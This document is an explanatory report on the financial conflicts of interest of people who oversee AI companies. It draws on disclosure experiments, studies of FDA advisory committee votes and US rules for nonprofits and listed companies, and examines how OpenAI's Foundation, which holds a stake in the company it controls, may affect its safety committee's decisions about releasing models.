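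A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, produced the same pattern. Of these advisers, 39% chose the conflicted scheme when the choice was secret, 16% when they had to disclose it, and 23% when disclosure was optional but their partners would learn if they had declined to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein conclude that disclosure can improve advice by discouraging people from taking on a conflict. Its effect on advisers who take the conflict anyway is less clear. In the experiment with 101 pairs, their advice was on average 52 dots too high with disclosure and 99 too high without it, but there were only 48 such advisers and the difference was not statistically significant.

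Other laboratory studies have found benefits from disclosure even without that choice, but researchers disagree about how much weight to give them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. This criticism has merit, because a real adviser may be sincere and partly right. But Cain is defending a position he helped establish, and the coin-jar experiment can also be criticized as artificial because it used anonymous strangers and small payments.

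Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, describes a "burden of disclosure", in which people trust advice less after learning of the adviser's conflict of interest but feel more pressure to follow it. A patient who turns down a doctor's recommendation after such a disclosure, for example, may seem to be accusing the doctor of greed. Disclosure can also raise trust when the advice goes against the adviser's own interest. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a study of how British health professionals declare their interests, describes an experiment in which participants trusted a doctor more after learning that the doctor would have earned a fee from a test he or she advised against. Sah and Feiler (2020) call this effect the "altruistic signal" in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*.

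Field evidence is also mixed. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’* reports that when researchers in the United States mailed patients a letter about their doctors' conflicts of interest, the patients' trust did not change overall. Among those who still remembered the letter three months later, about a fifth said they trusted their doctor more. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises research on American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. After Massachusetts passed such a law, prescriptions of several kinds of drug fell, including cheap generic versions as well as branded ones. This suggests that the law did not work only by weakening the influence of companies that make branded drugs. After a 2012 federal law, average payments hardly changed, and companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors. Some doctors may have preferred to have nothing to declare, as in Sah and Loewenstein's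 experiments, while others accepted more.

### Votes on new drugs

Advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a closer match for a safety board than auditors or the students in coin-jar experiments. Their members are outside experts who vote on questions about a drug's safety and effectiveness, and some have financial ties to the drug's maker, known as the sponsor. The committees advise the FDA, which makes the final decision and often doesn't consult them. According to *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, an article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, only 21% of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2001 had gone to a committee meeting first.

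Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour of members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting in the sponsor's favour, a member tied only to the sponsor would have about a 60% chance. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds of members with no ties, a difference that could be due to chance.

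The strongest result was for people who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor. Their odds of voting favourably were almost five times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 83%. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) adds that members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it were also more likely to vote favourably, if they had no ties to competitors. Members who received fees from both the sponsor and its competitors voted less favourably than members with no ties.

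These results are weaker evidence than they first appear that ties to several companies cancel out. The two figures, 1.49 and 1.16, are not far apart, and each comes from a comparison with members who had no ties. A significant result for one group and a non-significant result for another do not establish that the groups differ. Testing several categories also made it more likely that a striking result would appear by chance.

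The main confounder is selection. A company is likely to invite experts who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board, and experts who doubt the drug may decline. Those who join would vote for the drug even without being paid. Selection could also explain the weaker pattern among people with many ties, who may be prominent specialists whom many companies want to hire. Nobody assigned these ties at random, so the figures cannot show how much of the difference the money caused.

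Earlier studies of FDA advisory committees found weaker evidence that conflicts of interest affect votes. Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen, an American consumer group, examined 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. They found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and members' votes, and calculated that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed any committee's recommendation, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. A study the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no statistically significant link. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later analysis that also found little practical effect on outcomes.

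These results are compatible with Pham-Kanter's. Her sample was much larger, so she could detect a modest tendency that smaller studies would miss. Also, only about 13% of those present at the median meeting reported a financial conflict, and a modest tendency among so few people will rarely change the result of a vote.

All of this research covers ties that members reported themselves. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines the committee members who represent the public. Some are active in advocacy groups that receive money from drug companies, and the FDA has given these ties less attention than the finances of its scientists. An overseer of an AI company who runs a charity that receives a grant from the company would be in a similar position.

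### Credit ratings and stock analysts

Borrowers often pay the credit rating agencies that judge how likely they are to repay their debts. In a 2011 study described by Duflo and colleagues, Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Comparing the same companies removes differences between borrowers, but the agencies may also differ in their methods and in what companies tell them. Those differences less easily explain why the gap was wider where more business was at stake, though a large client could also be harder to rate.

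John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams within a single rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors, more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The size of the disagreement between the teams also predicted later downgrades. Because the teams shared a name and an owner, this comparison avoids some of the differences between separate agencies, but the teams may still have had different skills or information.

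The record of stock analysts suggests that financial ties biased their recommendations, but it offers no such comparison. In the 1990s many analysts worked for banks that were seeking fees from the companies they covered. Cain reports that recommendations to buy outnumbered recommendations to sell by about six to one early in the decade and fifty to one by its end. Less than a month before the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still recommended buying its shares. Conflicts of interest probably contributed to these recommendations, but a long rise in share prices would make honest analysts more optimistic too, and Enron had misled analysts by overstating its profits.

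### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

The Gujarat reform applied to measurements that someone else could repeat within days. A safety trustee's estimate that the chance of a disaster is 0.4% rather than 1% can't be checked this way, because a release that goes well is consistent with both figures. Two of the reform's four parts, paying for accuracy and checking results with a second reading, therefore have no counterpart for trustees making such judgements.

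Those parts could be applied to the people who test AI models. A second team can often repeat a test of whether a model can carry out a particular dangerous task. A public body could assign testers to companies, pay them from a common fund and repeat a random sample of their tests. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other sectors, and there are far fewer qualified testers of AI models than auditors of textile plants. But reliable test results would also help disinterested trustees, who otherwise depend on what executives and employees choose to tell them.

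Trustees also face different temptations from auditors. An audit firm in Gujarat had many clients and wanted a reputation that would attract more. A trustee oversees one company, makes very few important decisions, and may want another term or a later job there. Random assignment would be impractical with so few suitable candidates, but length of service is easier to change. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, whereas Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for overseers who need time to understand a complicated client.

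The effect of disclosure depends largely on whether the overseer can avoid the tie. A director who would have to publish a shareholding can sell it or decline the post, as many of Sah and Loewenstein's advisers declined the conflicted pay scheme. A director of the OpenAI Foundation cannot decline the Foundation's own stake in OpenAI, so publishing that stake does not encourage directors to avoid it. Publication can still inform the public, but outsiders can do less with the information than the estimators, who could write down a lower value for a jar of coins if they distrusted the suggested one. An outsider who distrusts a board's decision to release a model is still affected by the release.

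None of this evidence covers personal ties such as friendship. A director who owns no shares but owes the seat to the chief executive would count as having no ties in the drug-committee data, and the experiments paired strangers. The studies are therefore much more relevant to whether overseers are disinterested than to whether they are independent.

Most members of the drug committees had no reported financial conflict and could outvote the few who did, a protection that AI companies may lack. Every member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits on the board of the same foundation, whose wealth rises and falls with the company's value. If that stake makes the foundation's directors more willing to approve a release, the committee has no majority without the same tie to outvote them.

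## Disclosure rules: what the public can learn about overseers' finances

An overseer may give up a financial tie to avoid having to publish it, as many advisers did in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments. That can happen only where a rule requires publication, and no American rule specifically requires it of safety overseers at AI companies. The public depends instead on general rules for nonprofits and listed companies. Those rules exist mainly to protect charitable money and investors, so they require detailed disclosure from some overseers and none from others.

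### Nonprofits

Most large American nonprofits file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and must show it to anyone who asks. It lists every director and trustee and the pay each received from the nonprofit and its related organisations. Schedule J breaks this pay down into salary, bonuses and other benefits for anyone who received more than $150,000 in total. The form does not require directors to list their investments.

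Schedule L covers a nonprofit's dealings with insiders. Under IRS draft instructions for tax years from 2024, insiders include directors, officers, founders, large donors and their relatives, and any business in which such people own more than 35%. The nonprofit must report business with an insider if payments exceed $100,000 in a year, or if a single deal exceeds $10,000 or 1% of the nonprofit's revenue, whichever is greater. It must also report a salary of more than $10,000 paid to a director's relative.

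The 35% threshold excludes many financial ties. In one of the IRS's examples, a nonprofit pays $150,000 to a law firm where a director's child works. The nonprofit must report the payments if the child owns 36% of the firm, but not if the child is a junior lawyer there. It also does not have to investigate such ties. It can send insiders a questionnaire once a year and rely on their answers, even if an answer turns out to be wrong.

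Grants to other charities are also exempt from Schedule L. If a nonprofit gives money to a charity that one of its directors runs, the charity's name will normally appear in the return's general list of grants, but readers have to spot the director's connection themselves.

For an AI company under a nonprofit's control, the biggest gap is that Schedule L covers only the nonprofit's own dealings, so a director's business could sell to the commercial company without appearing there. Schedule R would not show the sale either, because it covers related organisations and the nonprofit's transactions with them, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024). A large enough deal with a related company can stop a director from counting as independent elsewhere on the return. But the nonprofit reports only the number of independent directors there, according to the IRS's *Exempt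 organizations annual reporting requirements*, so the public would not learn which director had failed the test.

The return also arrives late. A nonprofit has until mid-May to report on the previous calendar year, and can extend the deadline to mid-November. The public might not read about a deal from January 2026 until November 2027.

### Listed companies

Companies listed on an American exchange have to disclose more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires a yearly table of the shares each director owns, and directors must report most trades in the company's shares within two business days. If an overseer sits on a listed company's board, anyone can find out how much that person would gain if the share price rose.

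Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* (eCFR), requires a company to describe any deal above $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, owners of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and close relatives of any of them. The company must name the person and give the approximate value of the deal and of the person's interest in it.

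Several exclusions weaken this rule. Owning part of the other business does not by itself give a person a reportable interest if all the company's related persons together own less than 10% of that business. Neither does sitting on its board. A company can also leave out deals whose price it set by competitive bidding.

Most companies make these disclosures once a year, in the proxy statement they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. A deal signed just after one proxy statement may not appear until the next, and an overseer could vote on several models in the meantime. A company about to list must also cover two earlier years in its prospectus, so a first listing can reveal older deals.

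None of this covers a director's stake in a competitor that does no business with the company. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, reported that proxy statements leave out such conflicts because the rules do not require companies to disclose them. Companies may also leave out whether a director stepped aside from a decision. Meta's 2023 proxy statement mentioned the company's purchase of a business in which a director had a small stake, but not whether he had recused himself.

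### What "independent" means on Nasdaq

Item 407 of Regulation S-K requires a listed company to name the directors it considers independent under its stock exchange's definition. Under Nasdaq's definition, a director is not independent if he or she:

- has worked for the company in the past three years;
- has received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, apart from board fees and a few other exceptions; or
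- is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive of a business that trades with it, if the payments in a year exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more.

Other tests cover relatives, auditors and executives who sit on each other's boards. Beyond these limits, the company's board decides whether a relationship would interfere with a director's judgement.

Owning shares in the company does not by itself prevent a director from counting as independent under Nasdaq's rules, because the test mainly concerns ties to management. A director with a billion dollars of the company's stock can therefore qualify despite having a large financial interest in releasing its next model. The public cannot infer from the label "independent" that a director is disinterested.

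Item 407 also requires less detail than Item 404. If the board considered other ties before finding a director independent, eCFR's *Corporate governance* requires the company to describe them "by specific category or type", but not to give an amount. In court, a phrase such as "minority interest in a supplier" will seldom be specific enough to overcome Delaware's presumption in favour of a director found independent.

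The independence rules are looser for a controlled company, in which one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq does not require such a company to have a majority of independent directors or to let them decide pay and nominations, but its audit committee must still be independent. Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026) lists controlled companies among those exempt from some requirements, and Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company in its prospectus. A company that uses the exemption must disclose this and explain why it qualifies, and it remains subject to Item 404.

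No Nasdaq rule requires a safety committee. Under Item 407, companies must name the members of their audit, pay and nominating committees and say how often each met, but they don't have to do the same for a committee that can stop a model's release.

### Laws on frontier AI

The new laws on advanced AI deal almost entirely with safety practices. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that put it into effect. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has a similar requirement, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A company can describe a safety committee in such a framework without disclosing the members' financial holdings.

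The RAISE Act requires one financial disclosure. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a privately held large developer must file a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives January 1, 2027 as the date the law takes effect. The list will help show who has power over a private lab, but it would not include an overseer with a $1 billion stake in a company worth $500 billion, where 5% is $25 billion. It also would not include an overseer who owned part of a supplier.

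The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give the staff who assess serious risks enough independence, and to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. This could lead a company to reconsider how it pays those staff, but the chapter does not require anyone to publish a director's or trustee's investments.

The main federal proposals pending in December 2026 also focus on the models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, they would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Such a regulator might ask about an overseer's conflicts of interest when deciding how far to trust a lab's own review, but this would not create a duty to disclose them to the public.

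### One start-up under different rules

Suppose Ana sits on a lab's safety committee and owns 12% of a start-up but doesn't work there. The start-up has $40 million in yearly revenue, including $3 million from software the lab buys to run its models. Ana's share of those sales is about $360,000. If the committee delays the next model, the lab will buy less of the software.

If the lab is a private company, the public learns nothing. Investors may demand a list of such deals, but they don't have to share it. The RAISE Act would reveal Ana's interest only if she owned at least 5% of the lab itself.

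If the lab is publicly listed and Ana is one of its directors, Item 404 requires the lab to publish her name, her stake in the start-up, the $3 million and the approximate value of her interest. The lab could still call her independent under Nasdaq's rules, because she neither runs nor controls the start-up. It could not do so if she were the start-up's chief executive, because $3 million is more than 5% of the start-up's revenue.

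Ana's 8% stake would fall below the threshold in Item 404 unless her relatives or other insiders at the lab owned enough of the start-up to bring the total to 10%. Below that threshold, the company would have to disclose the tie only if it called her independent and its board had considered the stake, and even then it would only have to describe the type of tie. If Ana were an outside expert on the committee, with no seat on the board, Item 404 would generally not cover her, however much of the start-up she owned.

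Now suppose the lab is private and controlled by a nonprofit, and Ana sits only on the nonprofit's board. Her 12% stake is far below the 35% threshold in Schedule L. Even a 40% stake would not put the deal on the schedule, because the lab, rather than the nonprofit, made the payments. If the lab counted as a related organisation, the nonprofit would report one fewer independent director, without naming her.

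Listing a lab's shares on a stock exchange would not necessarily make its overseers' finances public. If OpenAI listed its commercial company, disclosure rules for directors and executive officers might not apply to Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee but is only an observer on that company's board.

Finally, suppose Ana is a trustee who helps elect a listed lab's directors. Item 404 does not list trustees as related persons. She might still count as one if the SEC's ownership rules treated her as an owner of the trust's voting shares, but that is uncertain where several trustees share the vote. A trust that is not tax-exempt does not file Form 990 either. The public therefore relies largely on what the company volunteers, such as Anthropic's description of its trustees as disinterested. A company can be sued over a false statement in a prospectus, which gives the public some reason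 to trust the description, but it does not show what the trustees own.

The table shows what these rules would make public about Ana's tie to the start-up.

| Ana's position | Owns 8% | Owns 12% | Owns 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a private lab | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Director of a listed lab | The type of tie, at most | Her name, the payments and her interest | Her name, the payments and her interest |
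| Director of a nonprofit that controls a private lab | Nothing | Nothing | One fewer independent director, unnamed |
| Trustee who elects a listed lab's directors | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

### The SEC's plans to require less

Federal regulators are moving towards less disclosure. In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Atkins, invited suggestions for focusing the rules on material information, meaning information important to investors (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). In November the SEC proposed a major cut to the rules on pay. Most companies would report pay for only the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of five executives, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). They could also leave out an executive's perks worth up to $150,000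 in total, up from $10,000 now. If a lab's research chief helps decide whether a model is safe and is among its best-paid people, the public would no longer see that person's pay.

The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) mainly concerns pay but also proposes changes to Item 404. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the current rules still apply, and that if the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, most companies would first have to follow them in 2029.

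An earlier proposal could matter more for a newly listed lab. In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending some of the lighter rules for smaller companies to most listed companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026). The National Law Review adds that a company would have to file reports for 60 months before it could enter the category with the fullest duties. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so it could not enter that category before late 2031, whatever its size. Small companies do not currently have to describe how they review deals with insiders. If the SEC extended that exemption too, the public could see that a director's start-up had sold to the lab without learning who had approved the deal.

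SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has also suggested raising the $120,000 threshold in Item 404 to better reflect what is material, according to Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*. This makes sense for investors, since $120,000 hardly matters to them at a company with billions in revenue. It makes much less sense for judging an overseer, because whether $360,000 could influence Ana depends on her wealth, not on the lab's size.

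### Should overseers disclose more?

The case for fuller disclosure is that a few people can approve a product that puts many others at risk, and the people at risk cannot find out what the approvers stand to gain. A narrow rule would close most of the gaps. Each large lab could name everyone who has the power to stop a release or to choose the people who can, whatever their titles. It could publish their stakes in the lab and in its suppliers, customers and competitors, and record when they recused themselves. The rule would apply to private labs, nonprofits and trusts.

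Privacy is a fair objection, especially for relatives who never chose a public role, but the rule would not have to require exact sums or a full list of assets. Senior American officials already report their investments in broad bands of value, and a safety overseer's report could leave out anything unconnected with AI. Cost is a weaker objection. Nili (2017) considers it in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, which discusses better disclosure about independent directors at public companies generally, and a rule for the overseers of a few AI labs would cover far fewer people.

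The concern that disclosure would discourage recruits is harder to dismiss. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that companies often choose directors for their knowledge of the industry, and people with that knowledge tend to have investments in it. A lab that lost every such candidate might end up with overseers who could not follow a technical argument. But a disclosure rule would still let these people serve, and it would do some good if it led some of them to sell their stakes first. Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, went much further, telling Meyer that directors with stakes in competing AI businesses should give up one of the two roles, because AI affects too much of a company's work for recusal to be enough.

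The best-supported objection to disclosure is that it can falsely reassure people. In the coin-jar experiments, advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing their conflict. A published list of holdings also would not show friendships or hopes of a later job. Nili raises the possibility that there would still be questionable "independent" directors even with better disclosure. Even shareholders, who can vote, seldom vote against a conflicted director. Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School told Meyer that "it's very rare that someone is going to get voted out".

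This is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a substitute for removing conflicts, but it does little to justify secrecy. The public is already reassured with words such as "independent" and "disinterested", but isn't given the figures needed to check them. Those figures would be most useful to someone with the authority to act on them. California's attorney general, for example, already has an agreement with OpenAI about its safety committee, and could ask why a member with a stake in a supplier took part in a decision to release a model.

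## OpenAI's documents: a foundation that owns part of the company it controls

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, in return for promises about safety and control. The fullest public text of these promises is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware obtained nearly the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The terms are fairly clear about the powers of OpenAI's overseers but much less clear about what they own.

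### Control comes from one kind of share and money from another

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors because it holds all of the company's Class N stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create most new classes of shares that can vote on directors.

The 26% stake that the Foundation held after the restructuring is ordinary stock, which brings in money but is not the source of its control. People easily confuse shares with control. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that the Foundation had ceded 74% control, when others had received 74% of the shares.

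Shareholders can also remove directors, though only within limits. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a campaign of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the original plan, cites a provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that requires a two-thirds shareholder vote. Shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months, currently three of its nine voting members. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support the removal. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Shareholders could therefore punish a director, but they could not easily take over the board.

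The Foundation could also give up control, since its board decides whether to keep the Class N stock. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, so stopping the change would probably require going to court.

### Worked example: a halted release and the Foundation's budget

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3% of the company, worth about $190 billion.

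If the Safety and Security Committee now halted a major release and investors responded by valuing OpenAI at 10% less, the company's value would fall by $85 billion and the Foundation's stake by $19 billion. In March the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, its loss would equal nineteen years of spending. The table also shows what the Foundation could spend at 5% of its stake a year, the rate that American law requires of private foundations, though not of this one.

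| Fall in OpenAI's value | Foundation's stake | Loss to the Foundation | Yearly spending at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $190 billion | None | $9.5 billion |
| 10% | $171 billion | $19 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 25% | $142.5 billion | $47.5 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 50% | $95 billion | $95 billion | $4.8 billion |

Nobody on the committee loses money in this example, but the charity they serve has less money for its plans, which include $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI.

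The example overstates the effect of a short delay. The Foundation loses money only if the price is still low when it sells its shares, and a charity that plans to hold them for decades can wait. But the loss would last if a rival used the delay to take OpenAI's customers.

The Foundation could also weaken this financial tie without giving up control. Nothing in the memorandum makes its Class N powers depend on the size of its stake, so it could gradually sell ordinary shares and invest the money elsewhere. But it would have fewer votes to protect a director from other shareholders, and it would need buyers for a very large holding. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets, according to the Economic Security Project. A halt would no longer reduce the budget of the committee's own institution if a separate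 body held the shares.

The argument over whether the Foundation received enough involves a similar trade-off. Mowshowitz argued before the restructuring that a fair price would have left the Foundation with more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That would have meant far more money for charity, but it would also have roughly doubled what the Foundation would lose from any fall in OpenAI's value.

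### The warrant

The Foundation holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. OpenAI says the warrant pays more the further the price is above that level. The restructuring valued the company at about $500 billion, so if the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than about $5 trillion for the warrant to pay. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation could receive.

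This kind of warrant rewards risk-taking. Suppose one strategy is certain to raise the share price eightfold, while another has an even chance of raising it sixteenfold or making the shares worthless. The average result for ordinary shares is the same, but the warrant can pay out only under the risky strategy.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will encourage the Foundation to favour speed and could bias the committee's decisions about releases. Gambling seems a more serious risk than haste, because if the payout depends on the share price at the end of the fifteen years, a delay of a few months in 2026 matters only if OpenAI never catches up.

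### How directors must treat safety

An ordinary public benefit corporation must balance its mission against shareholders' returns. On "safety and security issues", however, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee.

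This is the strongest protection in the agreement, but its scope is uncertain. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

The rule may not fully exclude money either. The Foundation is a stockholder, so directors should ignore its gains as they would any other investor's. But a director may sincerely believe that $19 billion for medical research and AI safety would help AI benefit humanity, and so count the money as part of the mission. The Foundation's stake would then influence the decisions the rule is meant to protect from it. The memorandum does not address this argument.

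The committee has become much stronger since its creation. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a committee of four directors, including Altman, that could only make recommendations to the full board. The 2025 memorandum confirms the committee's power to halt a release and requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. Neither this contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority is public.

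OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that the memorandum requires the company to publish, contains another promise that could be very expensive to keep. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Delaware terms require the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. But the commitment is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to legally bind the company, according to Not For Private Gain.

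### Who can enforce the terms

The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, and it should also be able to enforce the contract on safety approvals, since it is a party to it. The main enforcers outside OpenAI are the attorneys general of California and Delaware. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's written consent. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

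Members of the public are not parties to the memorandum, and it gives them no right to sue. But OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Some of the Foundation's directors must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter.

The attorneys general could act if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but they would have to prove why its members decided as they did, and a committee that approves a release can nearly always point to some benefit for humanity. Not For Private Gain therefore calls on the attorneys general to require written records made at the time of each important decision. Such records would help a great deal, because a rule about what directors may consider is very hard to enforce without evidence of what they considered.

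### Nine people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. By the autumn of 2026, nine of eleven did. Every voting member of the company's board also sits on the Foundation's board, which can dismiss them, and they hold a large majority of its seats.

The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap. California's memorandum required that, within a year, at least one "current" Foundation director besides Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI described this at the time as a second director "transitioning" to that role, which suggests that someone would leave the company's board. Instead, the Foundation appointed a new director, Paul Christiano, in September 2026. His appointment clearly meets Delaware's version, which requires only that two directors be outside the company's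 board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

The number of people on both boards rose in July, when the bank chiefs David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both. Their banks are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles both banks on its website. These ties could create a conflict of interest when OpenAI sets prices or negotiates a contract. It is less clear that they would make the two men careless about safety, since banks have good reasons to want secure and reliable models.

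The memorandum also requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides which directors qualify. OpenAI's published list, from before the bank chiefs joined, describes every director except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. All six sit on the company's board, so if those ties disqualified them, only three of its nine voting members would be independent.

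OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner, but a listing would not necessarily bring a stricter test of independence. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at more than $3.7 billion. Nasdaq's limit would be 5% of OpenAI's revenue, so even on that old figure, a bank could spend about $185 million a year with OpenAI before the bank's chief executive stopped counting as an independent director of OpenAI.

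### Directors' pay and shares

California's memorandum does not set directors' pay or forbid them to own shares in OpenAI Group. Directors of a charity cannot take a share of its earnings, as Fortune notes, but they can receive fees for their work and own stock in a company the charity controls.

The Foundation's tax return will show each director's pay but not their shares. The return for 2026, the first full year under the new structure, may not appear until November 2027.

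According to Transformer, Altman took no equity in the new company at the restructuring, and Christiano has written that he owns none. OpenAI does not give the other nine directors' holdings. It says only that current and former employees and investors together held 47% of the company when the restructuring closed, without naming them.

### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. As the committee's chair, he cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all meetings of the board and its committees, and he must receive the same information as the directors. In an interview that Fortune (2025) published, he said his job covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health as well as catastrophic risks.

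In May 2026 Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had objected, according to Not For Private Gain.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee uses its power. It shows that the committee acted and suggests that its decisions held. But Kolter did not say when the delays happened, why the committee wanted them or what they cost. Holding a model back for a few days is very different from giving up months of revenue, so the testimony does not establish how the committee would behave if safety were expensive.

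Christiano joined with a much bleaker public view of the risks than one would expect of a company director. His statement said there was now a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he said his decision neither endorsed nor criticized the company's safety practices. He has kept his post at the US agency that evaluates advanced models, though he must recuse himself from its evaluations.

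Christiano now has a seat on the committee. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests his appointment was a public relations move, because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices and about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. That may be partly true, but a company that wanted only a compliant overseer would be unlikely to choose someone who had put the risk of losing control of AI at 15%.

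He and Kolter may not be able to decide what the committee does. The memorandum bars only the chair from the company's board, and at least one other member, D'Angelo, sits on both boards. The memorandum does not specify how many votes the committee needs to halt a release.

### Who decides on a release

Day to day, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to management, which makes the decisions, though the committee can intervene. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging whether a model is safe to release, sets out the group's role. It dates from April 2025, six months before the memorandum. According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 the framework still did not reflect the committee's place in the Foundation or its agreed power to stop a release. OpenAI had promised in August to update it.

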